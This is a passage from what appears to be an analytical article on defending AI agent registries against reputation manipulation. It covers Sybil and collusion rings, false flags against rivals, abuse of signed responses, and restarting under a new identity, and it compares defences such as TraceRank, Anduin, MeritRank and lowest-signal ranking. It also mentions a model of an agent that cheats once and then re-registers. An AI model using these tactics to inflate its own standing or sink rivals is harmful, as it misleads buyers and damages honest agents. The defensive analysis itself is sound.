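Seliuchenko reports that flags with a severity of 0.5 reversed the gains of the two fake medical agents in the same-domain test, and that precision with these flags was 78 percent, the same as without an attack. In another test, flags with a severity of 0.95 reduced two malicious agents' reputation by 60 to 66 percent without changing legitimate agents' ranks. These tests show that flags work if reporters know which agents are fake, but in a live registry, identifying same-domain fakes is the difficult part.

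### What if the ring flags its rivals?

Seliuchenko didn't test false flags. The equation suggests they are a serious danger, because flags are kept in a separate table, so a ring can flag rivals without weakening its members' support for each other. With α = 0.85 and β = 0.15, each reporter can subtract up to 0.1275 times its own reputation. Members of a closed ring have the average reputation, T, so eight of them can subtract 1.02T, enough to wipe out an average rival's reputation. Fakes that nobody calls have only 0.15T each, so it would take 53 of them to do the same.

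This attack also depends on domain. A finance ring without medical reputation can't lower the reputation of medical agents, but a medical ring can. Separate scores for each domain therefore protect agents against false flags from outside their domain, just as they limit false praise.

TrustFlow gives six times as much weight to flags backed by a signed response from the accused agent. The signature proves that the agent sent the response, but not that the response was bad, so a ring member can call a rival once, receive a correct signed answer, and flag it as harmful. If the ranking also rescales each reporter's flags to add up to 1, as the convergence proof assumes, a reporter's only flag counts in full, whatever its severity or verification.

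A defender could require a deposit that reporters lose if a flag proves false. Prost modelled a similar rule for criticism of scientific papers and found that it also discouraged honest critics. When the penalty for a wrong criticism was twice that for a wrong endorsement, strongly risk-averse reviewers criticised 13 percent of clearly overrated papers, compared with 19 percent when the penalties were equal. In a second simulation, 98 percent of honest criticisms never reached a verdict because few independent readers looked at the criticised papers. Bad agents may also have few independent callers, which could leave flags against them unresolved, although checking an agent's answer is often easier than judging a paper.

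An operator can also abandon a flagged agent and register a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat once and restart with a damaged or new identity. The easier it is to restart, the less the threat of losing reputation deters cheating. Restarting is very easy under plain PageRank, because two new agents reach average reputation as soon as they call each other. A deposit that the agent loses for misconduct makes cheating more expensive, but it also raises the cost of honest operation, which can affect how much effort the agent puts into its work.

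### Taking the lowest of several signals

Each of these measures can fail by itself, so a defender may want to combine them. Averaging them lets an agent offset a bad result on one signal with a very good result on another. Ranking each agent by its lowest signal prevents this. A ring that inflates its call count would still rank low if it had no independent customers.

Prost tested the idea on simulated scientific authors. One signal measured how much recognition an author's work received. Others checked for suspicious patterns, such as endorsers with little trust, recognition that was mostly mutual, or many papers that nobody recognised. Most of these checks lowered an author's score only if the author was among the worst 2 percent. The table shows how far, in percentage points, attacks moved the rank of an established author of median quality.

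| Attack | Lowest signal | Average of signals | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machine-generated papers | +0.8 | −6.0 | +0.7 |
| 20 recognitions from Sybils | −49.6 | +0.5 | +4.9 |
| 400 recognitions from Sybils | −58.5 | +15.8 | +34.3 |
| 20 recognitions from a ring | −17.5 | −10.8 | +8.9 |
| 400 recognitions from a ring | −58.5 | −11.6 | +39.4 |

Ranking by the lowest signal stopped all but the smallest attack, because each larger one triggered a check. But it ranked honest authors less accurately, with a correlation of 0.51 between rank and true quality, compared with 0.62 for the average. The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together, had a correlation of 0.57 and also made every attack lose rank. Prost therefore doesn't claim that the lowest signal is the better choice. The attacks were also fixed, and an operator who adapts to the checks might do better.

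A theorem in the same paper explains when the method can work, using a simplified model where effects and costs grow in proportion to effort. Ranking by the lowest signal still fails if some mix of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs. Otherwise, the attacker's net gain is at most the difference between the highest and lowest signals the account would have without cheating. The defender therefore needs signals that the same trick can't raise together. Call counts and payments from independent customers would be a better pair than call counts and the number of partners, which a ring can raise together with a few internal calls.

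Checks that flag only the worst few percent also fail against a large ring. In Prost's second simulation, a coalition made up 5 percent of authors, but the checks could flag only 2 percent. Without checks, coalition members ranked 45 points higher than honest authors of similar quality. With the checks, they still ranked 34 points higher. Adding a fixed limit on mutual recognition put them 27 points below the honest authors. This weakness in the checks is especially important for same-domain rings, because five fakes that are 5 percent of a registry may be half of a small domain.

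### The cost to newcomers and small fields

Most of these defences give an honest newcomer little or no reputation at first. Anduin can't rate a new provider until a customer of one of the buyer's known providers has paid the new one. It also can't rate anything for a buyer who has no payment history. TraceRank gives a new service no reputation until a reputable wallet pays it.

Giving newcomers a higher starting rank makes it easier for others to escape a bad reputation by rejoining under a new name. In Prost's simulation, new identities started at about the 27th percentile, and 23 percent of honest authors would have ranked higher by restarting. If new identities had started at the median, about half of honest authors would have ranked higher that way. A deposit would make restarting less attractive, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

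It may be better to give newcomers a trial than to give them reputation. When the simulation reserved 10 percent of reading for the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper attracted at least five readers within eight weeks rose from 5 to 51 percent. A marketplace could similarly reserve a share of low-risk jobs for little-used agents. Rings would try to take those jobs, so the marketplace would need to limit each operator's share. Prost did not simulate that problem.

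Small specialist fields face several penalties at once. MeritRank reduces the reputation of a specialist that walks can reach only through one general-purpose agent. Under Iftode's rule, an honest agent with two partners gets only 40 percent of the diversity marks. Honest authors can also exceed Prost's limit of one half on mutual endorsements. For an author with five endorsements, the chance of this is 5.8 percent in a field where 20 percent of endorsements are mutual, and 50 percent where half are.

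The same fields may be cheap to attack, because under Anduin a fake provider only has to beat the best honest score, which tends to be low where customers have spent little. A defender can compare agents with others in their field instead of with the whole registry, and have a person review unusual cases before punishing anyone. Prost's simulation suggests that some honest authors would still be reviewed more than others. Those with one unusual habit came up for review 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the rest.

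### Matching defences to attacks

The table includes topic gates for comparison. In the first two columns, the ring tries to raise a fake agent in medical searches. It uses finance agents in the cross-domain case and medical agents in the same-domain case.

| Defence | Cross-domain ring | Same-domain ring | Hub spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic gate | Limits it, less so for related domains or blind edges | No protection | Little effect on what the spammer gains |
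| More weight for paid calls | Reduces the benefit of free trials, but the ring can pay itself | Same | Can backfire, because unpaid spam costs the ring less reputation |
| TraceRank | Blocks it unless a reputable wallet pays the fake | Same | Spammers gain nothing, but can lower a hub's score |
| Anduin | Requires real spending, probably on services the ring doesn't need | Requires real spending, but the ring may need the services | Charges the full price of each payment to a hub |
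| MeritRank | Limits the Sybils' gain to a multiple of honestly earned reputation | Same | No gain unless hubs call back |
| Ownership discount | Cuts a closed ring's gain from 6.7 to 1.3 if the defender links all its members | Same | No effect |
| Negative flags | Work if reporters recognise the fakes, and the ring can't easily flag medical rivals | Work if reporters recognise the fakes, but the ring can flag its rivals | Hubs can flag spammers |
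| Lowest of several signals | Works if the ring can't raise every signal | Same, but weaker in small domains | Works only if one signal measures it |
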